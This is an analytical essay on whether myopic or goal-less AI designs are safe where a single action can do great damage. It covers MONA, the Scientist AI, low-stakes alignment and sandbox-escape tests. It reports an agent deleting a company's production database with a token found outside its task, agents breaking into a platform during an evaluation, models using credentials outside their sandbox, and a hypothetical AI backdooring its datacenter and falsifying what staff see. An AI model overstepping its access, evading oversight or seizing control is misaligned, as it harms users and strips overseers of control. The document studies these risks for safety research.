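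It is also unclear how good the approval has to be. MONA worked in the programming task, where the approval ignored how thorough the tests were, and in the loan task, where it covered little beyond mentions of nationality. The main version of the grid game used perfect approval, taken from a policy already known to play correctly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to this approval, the agent could still do well without cheating, but it had to look further ahead as the noise increased. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval with models trained to predict whether an action belonged to honest play or to cheating. With the best of these models, the agent never cheated, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original ones. The absence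 of cheating is therefore weak evidence, because an agent that has learned so little may not have learned to cheat either.

*Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that developers could use MONA to make AIs that care only about the return on a single action. It argues that taking over the world would be "near impossible" for these AIs, because a takeover needs many actions. An AI that cared about a whole episode would be a greater risk if it regarded its entire deployment as one episode. However, the post calls the arguments for why separate actions could not cooperate very fragile. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) adds that AIs with such narrow wants often take little to satisfy, so an adversary could manipulate them.

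### The three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues would remove an AI's goals altogether. In 2025 they described agency as having three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence, roughly the same as capability, is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns to label pictures by fitting the observed data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give double weight to one of the labels.

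Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned with loss of control. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains power, so an intelligent AI with goals might resist shutdown, or hide its aims until nobody could stop it. They claim that these dangers require all three pillars, and that eliminating any one would be enough "to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk". This claim doesn't cover every category of that risk, or harm that involves no loss of control.

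Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues make the claim more cautiously in *The Scientist AI*, a later white paper from LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio is scientific director. They say that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the associated risks. They argue that a very intelligent system with vast affordances and no goals has no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction.

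The Scientist AI is a proposed design for AI without goals. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Developers would prepare its training data so that, for example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote those words. The Predictor could then learn what people claim without learning to repeat their claims or imitate their aims.

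The training must also not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers, a requirement the designers call consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be right. If the Predictor were rewarded when its released predictions came true, it might similarly learn to influence events to match them. It instead learns from a fixed set of past data. Fornasiere and colleagues say that its training signal "must be myopic", so the proposals for myopic and non-agentic AI overlap on this point.

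The Scientist AI also has few affordances, because it can only give probabilities. Bengio and colleagues restricted both its goals and its affordances so that one restriction would remain if the other failed. This is sensible engineering, but it complicates the argument about goals, because if a Scientist AI never did any harm, the reason might be either its lack of goals or its lack of access.

Users could undo both restrictions. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out each answer and report what happened. Together, the user and the system would form an agent with whatever access the user provided.

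One proposed safeguard has the Predictor estimate the harm that releasing an answer would do. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the recipe's chance of success at 55% and the chance that giving that answer would lead to harm at 30%, so the system withholds it. The Predictor could check another AI's actions in the same way.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a Scientist AI filtering prompts for a more powerful agent cannot reliably block all the harmful ones. Bengio and colleagues do require the Scientist AI to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but the paper argues that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. One possible reason is that people want an AI that acts, and the Scientist AI is built only to predict.

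### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the idea a mathematical form. Training begins from random settings and could end with many different predictors. The paper groups these by how far they are from the ideal answers. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then:

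probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If one in a billion predictors in every group were dangerous, and training could raise that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

These figures are illustrative, and the strength of the result depends on the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, which is unlikely by chance. They argue that *C* is small because training doesn't reward a predictor for its effects on the world. A hidden goal might still arise if it accompanied something that training does reward, so the bound depends on the assumption that this effect is limited.

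The argument for a small *R* works only for harms that need many coordinated errors. If one wrong answer were enough to cause the harm, dangerous predictors would not be rare. The paper therefore excludes harm from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes". It also excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

### Two meanings of "safe"

Advocates of myopic and non-agentic AI argue that such systems will not scheme or seek power. They do not claim that the systems can be installed anywhere without their mistakes doing serious damage. The accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital and in Hawaii call that broader kind of safety into question.

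Some of their statements sound broader, such as Bengio's remark in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". But in their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define honesty as giving calibrated answers without trying to influence events, and they accept that poor data or too little computing power can make those answers mistaken. LawZero likewise writes that its method "produces neither sycophant nor schemer, but it does not thereby produce a saint", meaning that the Predictor can forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

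For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step safely smaller than one in which the agent could have an unacceptably dangerous effect. To follow this advice, developers need to know the most damage a single action could do, which depends on what the AI is connected to.

Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, also led a broader Google DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The report distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the AI does not know that its actions will cause the harm. In its example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

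To address AI mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable AI, checks on its actions, staged deployment and keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes. None of these requires changing the AI's goals or how far ahead it looks, and the last restricts its access. Their paper does not pursue these measures because they expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones. They write that such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because they count only harm to humanity as a whole as "severe". Even the CrowdStrike outage would probably not meet that standard.

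## Is a myopic or goal-less AI safe at a high-damage access point?

Researchers who propose myopic or non-agentic AI mostly leave honest mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. But whoever installs such an AI still has to decide what to connect it to, and might give it more access because its design seems harmless. A short argument suggests that this would be unwise:

1. From some access points, a single action can do great harm.
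2. An action can be harmful without serving any long-term aim.
3. Making an AI myopic, or removing its goals, does not stop it from taking such actions.
4. Therefore, neither change makes an AI safe at those access points.

The conclusion follows only if "safe" covers accidents as well as scheming. It also doesn't show that a myopic AI is dangerous at a high-damage access point, because the AI might make very few mistakes. In that case, people would have reason to trust it because of its low error rate, which they would have to establish separately.

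### Does each step hold?

Whether a single action can do great harm depends partly on what counts as one action. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the myopic training method MONA, end a step wherever the AI gets a reward or a response it could react to. Their examples of natural steps are one turn of dialogue and one HTTP call (a request to a web server). The officer in Hawaii sent the missile alert with a menu choice and a click in a web application, and CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all customers in one session. An AI could do either in a step or two. Knight Capital's loss, by contrast, built up over more than 4 million trades. One installation mistake set them off, but no single trade did great harm, and the average loss per trade was about $115.

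The accidents also support the claim that an actor can do harm without a long-term aim. The officer wanted to protect people in the next few minutes, and Knight's router had no aims at all. But some harms do seem to need a long-term aim. Taking over a country would require many coordinated actions, which an AI is very unlikely to carry out by accident. The argument therefore applies to harm that one action or one runaway process can do, and has little bearing on the takeovers that worry most advocates of these designs.

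Myopic training can prevent some wrong actions. In the programming experiment, the model trained with MONA wrote better programs than the one trained in the ordinary way. But better programs can still contain bugs, and MONA doesn't limit the damage a bug can do. Bengio and colleagues (2025) list reducing the scope of an AI's actions and shortening its planning horizon as separate ways to lower risk, so a developer who has done one may still need to do the other.

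### A rare $5 billion error and a common $1,000 error

Suppose two AI systems each make 10,000 decisions a day. System A errs once in 10 million decisions, and each error costs $5 billion, roughly what one estimate put on the CrowdStrike outage for the largest American companies. System B errs once in 1,000 decisions, but its access is so limited that no error can cost more than $1,000. If every error by System B costs the full $1,000, the expected losses are:

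System A: 10,000 × 1/10,000,000 × $5 billion = $5 million a day

System B: 10,000 × 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $10,000 a day

System A is 10,000 times as reliable, but its expected loss is 500 times as large.

Neither sum includes how far ahead the system plans, so the planning horizon could matter only by changing one of the other numbers. Suppose a far-sighted version of System A would also deliberately sabotage one decision in a million, at the same cost each time. That would add $50 million a day. Making the system myopic might remove all of that added cost, which would be a very large benefit, but accidental errors would still cost $5 million a day.

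System A would probably have the better record too, and someone who compared the two systems after a year would probably trust it more. It errs about once in 1,000 days, so it has a 69% chance of getting through a year without an error, while System B errs ten times a day.

System A's developers could bring its expected loss down to System B's by reducing its error rate to one in 5 billion. They would then need about 15 billion decisions without an error to be 95% confident that they had succeeded, which would take about 4,100 years at 10,000 decisions a day. Simulation would be faster, but would help only if it reproduced the faults that matter. Alternatively, the developers could keep the current error rate and limit the damage from each error to $10 million. Engineers can check such a limit by examining what the system is connected to, although the NotPetya attack showed that they may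 miss some connections.

Expected losses also don't show the risk of ruin. Many companies could pay for System B's errors indefinitely but would not survive a single error by System A.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In the post *low stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the AI starts to behave badly, they can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

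Christiano's formal definition uses two quantities. The first, *ρ*, is the most that any one decision could change the outcome if the AI behaved well from then on. The other, *k*, is the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the AI on what has happened. Over *T* decisions, the AI should fall short of a well-aligned one by no more than an amount proportional to:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

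Because of the square root, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But the target is useful only if *ρ* × *k*, the most damage the AI could do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

The access point largely determines *ρ*, in effect the most damage one decision can do. The personal notes *low vs high stakes alignment* suggest a retraining delay of one to three months. In 30 days, System B makes 300,000 decisions and loses about $300,000. If a new fault made every decision wrong, it could lose up to $300 million, though quicker retraining would reduce that loss. Retraining System A after every decision would still leave *ρ* × *k* at $5 billion, because a single error does all the damage. Similarly, CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then the file had gone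 to millions of machines.

Knight's router shows that small decisions can add up to large losses. A loss of $115 on one trade hardly matters to a large broker, but the router made about 1,500 trades a second and the staff took 45 minutes to stop it. Limited to one trade a second, it would have made 2,700 trades in that time and lost about $310,000 at the same average loss per trade. The access point therefore affects *k* as well as *ρ*, because it determines how many decisions can take effect before anyone responds.

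An AI can move from a low-stakes setting to a high-stakes one without any change to its training. Farquhar and colleagues mention preventing a computer-using AI from permanently deleting files. An AI that can only move files to a recycle bin may choose the wrong file just as often, but the user can get the file back. They warn that such limits are harder to set in unfamiliar environments, where an AI usually has many ways to produce the same result.

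They also describe what developers need to correct an AI after it misbehaves. Somebody must notice the problem, find a fix that doesn't break the AI, and be able to switch the AI off and replace it, all before it does high-stakes damage. System B's developers would have many chances to meet these conditions, while System A's might first learn of a fault from a $5 billion loss.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. An AI could still do enormous harm if people did not understand what the steps were adding up to. Myopia could be valuable in such a world, because a far-sighted AI might pursue a harmful plan through steps that each look harmless. Short-sighted designs therefore seem to offer more protection where harm takes many steps than where a single action is enough.

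### Can a short-sighted system foresee the damage?

An AI might avoid a disastrous action if it could predict the disaster. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what an AI's choices reveal about its knowledge of how its environment changes. In its mathematical setting, each action moves the environment from one state to another with a certain probability. A "world model" is an approximation of those probabilities.

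The paper's main theorem is about AIs that can achieve goals made up of a sequence of sub-goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and the AI must choose between two goals for 50 presses, having the door open at most *k* times or having it open more than *k* times. A competent AI will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and switch to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches about 15. An observer can then divide 15 by 50 to recover the 30%. If the AI always chooses perfectly, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is within about 6.5 percentage points of the true probability, or within 0.65 points with 5,000 presses.

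A separate theorem covers optimal myopic agents, whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed. Suppose the agent's goal is to set off an alarm, and two buttons are equally likely to do so. Either button is a perfect choice whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so an observer can't infer the chance from the agent's choice. Richens and colleagues use a case like this, in which all actions have the same effects, to prove that perfect myopic behaviour doesn't narrow down any of the probabilities.

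A flawless record on short-term tasks is therefore poor evidence that an AI could foresee damage. An AI that always found the quickest way to publish a software update might know nothing about what the update did to customers' computers afterwards.

But the theorem allows myopic agents to have a world model, even though they don't need one for their immediate goals. A language model that has learned from reports of past outages might predict a crash very well, even if developers then trained it to consider only immediate rewards. A strictly myopic agent would still give that prediction no weight if the crash came later. Richens and colleagues caution that their main theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

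Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) show in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that even the best behaviour for a single reward can reveal something about the environment. They assume that all possible environments are equally likely beforehand. With two states and two actions, there are four possible rules for choosing an action in each state, and each is best in a quarter of the environments, so learning which is best eliminates three-quarters of them. In general, with *n* states and *m* actions, learning the best rule provides *n* log *m* bits of information, even for an AI that looks only a limited number of steps ahead. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, because narrowing down the likely environments can still leave any particular probability uncertain. Exact ties, like the one between the two alarm buttons, also have zero probability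 under Harwood and colleagues' assumption.

Looking further ahead doesn't guarantee knowledge of rare disasters either. Suppose an action has a one in 10 million chance of causing a crash, and an AI perfectly handles goals with 10,000 sub-goals. The main theorem then guarantees an estimate only to within about 4.5 in a million, which is 45 times the true probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent may not need to learn about rare events. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and cannot see their whole environment. These conditions are closer to real installations, but the estimates are less accurate for agents that choose at random.

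An AI that kept performing well when its environment changed would give stronger evidence of foresight. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that such an agent must have learned an approximate model of causes and effects. Faults at CrowdStrike and Knight did no harm for months or years, until a new rule or a reused flag triggered them. An AI's good record before such a change would not show that it could predict the change's effects.

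### Can a far-sighted overseer prevent the damage?

Advocates of MONA can reply that the AI doesn't need foresight of its own, because its overseer can disapprove of actions that would cause harm later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's forecasts were ideal, an AI that looks one step ahead would perform as well over the whole task as the best far-sighted AI.

The overseer doesn't have to foresee every harm in detail. Farquhar and colleagues describe an AI that is supposed to make money using a computer and discovers that it can do so by emailing ransomware. Ordinary training might teach the AI to compress the code so that its developers' malware scanner misses it. With MONA, the AI has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look more useful to the overseer, even if the overseer had never thought about compression.

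This works because the AI gains nothing from hiding the harm. It works less well for honest mistakes that the overseer also doesn't foresee. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the faulty file, and four earlier releases of the same kind had caused no trouble, so an overseer would probably have approved the release.

Testing the file on one computer would have exposed the fault. MONA's approval must not depend on the observed results of an action, but this restriction applies only to training. Operators can still test an action and block it if the test fails, as long as they don't train the AI on the result.

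Approval during training also doesn't mean that anyone will check the AI's actions once it is deployed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project to judge an action during training, but such a project would take far too long for most live decisions.

Suppose System A did have a live overseer who stopped 99% of its harmful decisions. Its expected loss would fall from $5 million to $50,000 a day, still five times System B's. To match System B, the overseer would need to stop 99.8% of harmful decisions, which would be difficult when only one decision in 10 million is harmful. If the overseer wrongly stopped just one good decision in 1,000, there would be ten false alarms a day, or about 10,000 for every real error. People might start to ignore the alarms, much as the Citigroup trader in London overrode a list of warnings without scrolling through it.

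### Are accidents less dangerous than deliberate harm?

Farquhar and colleagues worry more about an AI that searches for a way to cheat than about one that stumbles on one, because harmful long-term strategies that look good are hard to find by luck.

This is convincing for harm that takes many steps. If a disaster needed ten particular actions, and each had an independent 1% chance of happening by mistake, the chance of all ten would be one in 100 billion billion. An AI that wanted the disaster could carry out all ten on purpose. But if the disaster needed only one of those actions, the chance of an accident would be 1%.

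Accidents also tend to reach a smaller share of the damage ceiling than deliberate attacks do, as the comparison of CrowdStrike with NotPetya suggested. The size of the gap depends on the access point. In Hawaii, an attack might have differed from the accident mainly after the first alert, because a malicious sender could have sent more alerts or tried to prevent a correction.

### Is a system that only answers questions safe?

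A system that answers one person's questions can usually do only limited damage, because that person can check the answer before acting on it. The Scientist AI, which would only give probabilities, is meant to benefit from this. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a question-answering system can affect the world through the people who use its answers. It may therefore have a great deal of what Miller and Shapiro call authority, even with very little permission.

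In one use that Bengio and colleagues propose, the Scientist AI's answers would have a more direct effect, because it would serve as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they happen. It would estimate the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and block the action if that probability was above a chosen threshold.

The Scientist AI would still only produce a probability, but another program would turn that number into a decision to block or allow. CrowdStrike's content file likewise took effect only through the driver that read it. The damage a wrong prediction could do depends on what the program reading it controls, so calling the Scientist AI a predictor does not show how large that damage could be.

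If the guardrail allows a harmful action, the guarded system can do as much damage as its access permits. This is usually no worse than having no guardrail, unless people have given the system more access because they trust the guardrail. A guardrail that stopped 99% of System A's errors would be well worth having if it did little harm itself.

Wrongly blocking an action can cause harm. Often it only causes a delay, but some systems cannot safely wait. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the guardrail with specialised AIs such as those in self-driving cars. If the guardrail wrongly blocked an emergency stop, the car would keep moving. They suggest that a simpler, more predictable AI could take over when the guardrail rejects an action. This would help if the simpler AI could handle the emergency.

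The guardrail could also fail before giving any answer. CrowdStrike's sensor was a protective monitor with no goals or long-term plans, and it failed while reading the rules it needed to tell attacks from harmless programs. A Scientist AI might not run in the core of an operating system, so it might not fail in the same way. But if thousands of companies could not act without its approval, one faulty update could stop all of them at once.

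Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a second instance of the Scientist AI when the stakes are high. They also design the system to always give the same answer to the same question, so an identical copy would repeat the first one's mistake if asked the same question. It might catch the mistake if asked a different question, such as what harm would follow from acting on the first answer, but both copies could still have the same gaps in their training data. An independently built guardrail would be less likely to share those gaps.

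Whoever installs a guardrail must also decide whether the AI can keep running when the guardrail fails. If it can, it runs without that protection. If it has to stop, the failure can cause an outage. Stopping is probably the better choice for a system that sends marketing emails, but it could kill the patient if the system controls a ventilator.

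## What happens when an AI can reach beyond the access it was given?

System B makes ten errors a day, and it is cheap to run only because none of them can cost more than $1,000. Its developers set that limit when they chose what to connect it to. The most serious objection to the claim that access sets the damage is that a capable actor may be able to get past such a limit, and may have a reason to.

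In the three accidents, the actors' access stayed the same. CrowdStrike's content file and Knight's router had no means of gaining more. The officer in Hawaii might have found a way, but had no reason to look for one. The NotPetya intruders did gain more access, using a single server at Merck to infect over 40,000 machines. An AI agent that can read files, run commands and write to people has some of the same means as those intruders, so the three accidents may be a poor guide to what it could do.

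### When the ceiling depends on the actor

The model has so far treated the ceiling, *A*, as fixed. To let it move, let *A*₀ be the ceiling of the access that people gave the actor, *A*₁ the ceiling of some further access point it might get to, and *q* the probability that an error takes effect from there. If errors reach the same share, *f*, of either ceiling, then:

expected loss = *p* × *f* × [(1 − *q*) × *A*₀ + *q* × *A*₁]

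Suppose that in one of every million errors, System B uses a password it has come across, and the error reaches a place where it costs $5 billion. The ordinary errors still cost about $10,000 a day. The rare ones add an average of $50,000 a day (10 × 1/1,000,000 × $5 billion), so they account for most of the expected loss. They are also unlikely to appear in System B's record, because at ten errors a day one would happen about every 270 years.

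Both capability and goals can affect *q*. An actor needs some skill to find a way to the further access point, and usually some reason to use it. The actor's traits then help determine its access, so traits and access are no longer rival explanations of the damage.

The weakest version of the access claim, that access limits the damage an actor can do, still holds if access includes everything the actor could obtain. But that limit then depends on the actor's capability. Estimating it would require knowing how good the actor is at finding passwords, exploiting software faults and persuading people to help. For a very capable AI, the limit might be too high to be useful for planning.

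In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the AI company Anthropic divides the risk of deploying Claude into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It says training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage "only grows as capabilities and access expand". By May 2026, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. People therefore caused much of the increase in possible damage by granting more access, but Anthropic counts growing capability as a separate cause.

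### Taking control of the datacenter

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that the typical catastrophic action by an AI would be much easier than the extraordinary feats that stories about dangerous AI often involve, such as designing molecular machines and paying a stranger to make them. He calls an action catastrophic if it is so bad that people could not accept it even if the AI did it very rarely and otherwise did what they wanted.

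In his main example, an AI writes code for the datacenter where it runs. It slips in a backdoor that gives it administrator control of every computer there. It then alters the staff's login program to intercept their commands and change what they see. Over the next month, the staff keep improving the AI, unaware that some of the information on their screens is false. By the end of the month, the AI is powerful enough to act openly.

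The backdoor would do almost no damage by itself, but it would raise the maximum damage the AI could do afterwards. It would also raise *f*, because people who cannot see what the AI is doing are unlikely to stop it. One commenter added that an AI in control of the datacenter would also control its own training, and that any other AI monitoring it from the same datacenter could no longer interfere.

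Another commenter objected that the example was too narrow, since an AI could also break into a server elsewhere or persuade somebody to buy computing power for it. Shlegeris mostly agreed, and later wrote that he should have named escape from the datacenter alongside control of it. The commenter thought the most likely disaster was a simpler one, in which a reckless developer gives the AI nearly complete control of its datacenter and its training from the start. That AI would not have to expand its access, so the original claim about access would fit this case well.

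Bengio and colleagues give the usual explanation for why an AI would want control of a datacenter, which is that more power helps with almost any goal. Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a report by Friday. It is more likely to succeed if it has a faster computer and if nobody can switch it off before then. It doesn't have to value either for its own sake.

This shows that power would be useful to the AI, but not that the AI will seek it. The AI would also have to notice the opportunity and be able to take it, and the gain would have to be worth the trouble and the risk of discovery. For example, asking a user for a missing file is often easier than stealing it.

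Still, an AI can reach beyond its access in pursuit of a modest aim. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether such an AI would also resist being turned off if shutdown would prevent it from getting a good score.

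### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI can also go beyond its intended access while trying to finish a routine job. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a programming tool, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

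The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a mismatch in some login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

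PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for every other command in Railway's API, including the one that deletes volumes. The agent sent that command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The volume held both the live database and Railway's backups of it, so the agent deleted both in nine seconds.

Crane places the deletion on a Friday, the day after Railway's 23 April announcement, which makes it 24 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

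That Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so every later booking and new customer was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were still paying for the service but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

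The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's account, 30 hours is how long he had been waiting, when he wrote, for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS was already running again on the old backup, with large gaps. By 27 April Railway had recovered the missing data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than it had looked on the Saturday, although the firms could not get that day's work back.

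### The token's scope and the agent's initiative

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's powers could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried the same sweeping powers, whatever it was created for. Abdelwahab responded for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that this token had the widest scope available. But he accepted that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the right choice obvious.

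Abdelwahab lists only limits on where these tokens work, while Crane also wanted limits on what they can do. The difference matters because PocketOS presumably needed the token for its live system's web domains, and a token that worked only in the live system might still have been able to delete the live database. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent out of that database, and one limited to domain commands could not have deleted anything there.

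The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* also faults PocketOS for storing such a token with its code. Crane had already written that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an action whatever the cause was. The agent also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands. But that rule was about git, a program that tracks changes to code, and it applied to deleting a database only by extension.

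The loss required both the agent's initiative and the token's scope. If the agent had stopped and reported the mismatch, there would have been no deletion that day. If the token had worked only in staging, PocketOS would at worst have lost a test copy, and its live business would have been unaffected. In the extended model, the agent's initiative raised *q*, and the token's scope determined *A*₁.

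The case also shows that an agent's authority can far exceed what it was permitted. PocketOS let the agent read its files, and one of them contained a token that gave it authority over the live database. The agent could have done this much damage ever since somebody saved the token where it could find it. A list of the tools that PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would not have revealed this.

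The agent needed no goal beyond its task. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab suggests that it wanted to keep the token, avoid shutdown or harm anyone. The AI in Shlegeris's example gathers power to use a month later, while this agent looked for a credential it needed for its next step. It may not have known that it was affecting the live system.

Abdelwahab argues that agents have "no real sense of blast radius", whereas a person knows that staging and live systems differ. He has an interest in blaming agents, as Crane does in blaming suppliers. People also misjudge their reach. The Citigroup trader in London knew the order would go to real markets but was wrong about its size by a factor of thousands.

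### The same weak sandbox, different models

Comparing different actors at the same access point would show how much their traits matter, and Anthropic has come close to doing this with its own models. It places an AI agent in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks the agent can use. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, and two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, did so in 3.3% and 5.1% of them (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*).

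Mythos 5.2 therefore used outside material about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. The difference seems to come from disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the opportunity. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, since Pogorelec reports that Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering and that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities.

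*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second test, which Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Each scenario gives the agent a routine task and places something outside the sandbox, such as a credential, that would help finish it. Every model faces the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios. PocketOS's agent was in a similar position when it searched for a token.

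The newer models reached outside the sandbox in 21% to 32% of these scenarios, but they seldom used what was there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Faisal gives rates of 0.6% to 1.6% for this kind of misuse, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Because the sandbox often failed to contain the newer models, the damage would have depended on what they did with that access.

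Instructions also made a large difference. When Anthropic removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, the share of scenarios in which the model reached outside the sandbox fell by 23 to 26 percentage points for five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the share by at most six points. A user who writes "look everywhere" may only want the agent to be careful, but may still make it more likely to leave the sandbox.

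Anthropic then described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed something they did not have. This made each model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic also added a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three measures, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and five of the six models never misused what they found.

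These figures do not predict how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and tested the models without its product safeguards. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts. Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If awareness also made the model more cautious in the sandbox tests, 3.1% is too low.

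Anthropic is also unsure why the newer models improved. Its researchers suspect that training the models to respect boundaries helped, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report (杨, 2026). If they are right, developers can change this disposition without making a model myopic.

If an agent uses outside material in 3.1% of tempting situations, and the situations are independent, it has about a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 of them. A better disposition reduces *q* but leaves *A*₁ unchanged, because what an outside credential can do doesn't depend on how often the agent uses one.

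### What a short horizon can prevent

Myopia could make an AI less likely to extend its own access. Shlegeris's example depends on an AI that plants a backdoor now and benefits weeks later. A myopic agent gives no weight to those weeks, so it lacks the main reason to plant one.

Myopia could therefore help keep the ceiling where people set it, which is a larger benefit than preventing a few deliberate errors at a fixed access point. Suppose that in nine out of ten of System B's $5 billion errors, the AI had gathered the access in an earlier episode to use later. If myopia prevented all of those errors, the added loss would fall from $50,000 to $5,000 a day. This saving depends on training that produces a myopic agent, which developers cannot take for granted.

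An agent that cares only about its current task may still reach beyond the access it was given if the task gives it a reason to. At PocketOS, the search for a token and the deletion were both part of one task, so an agent with no goals beyond that task would have had the same reason to do both.

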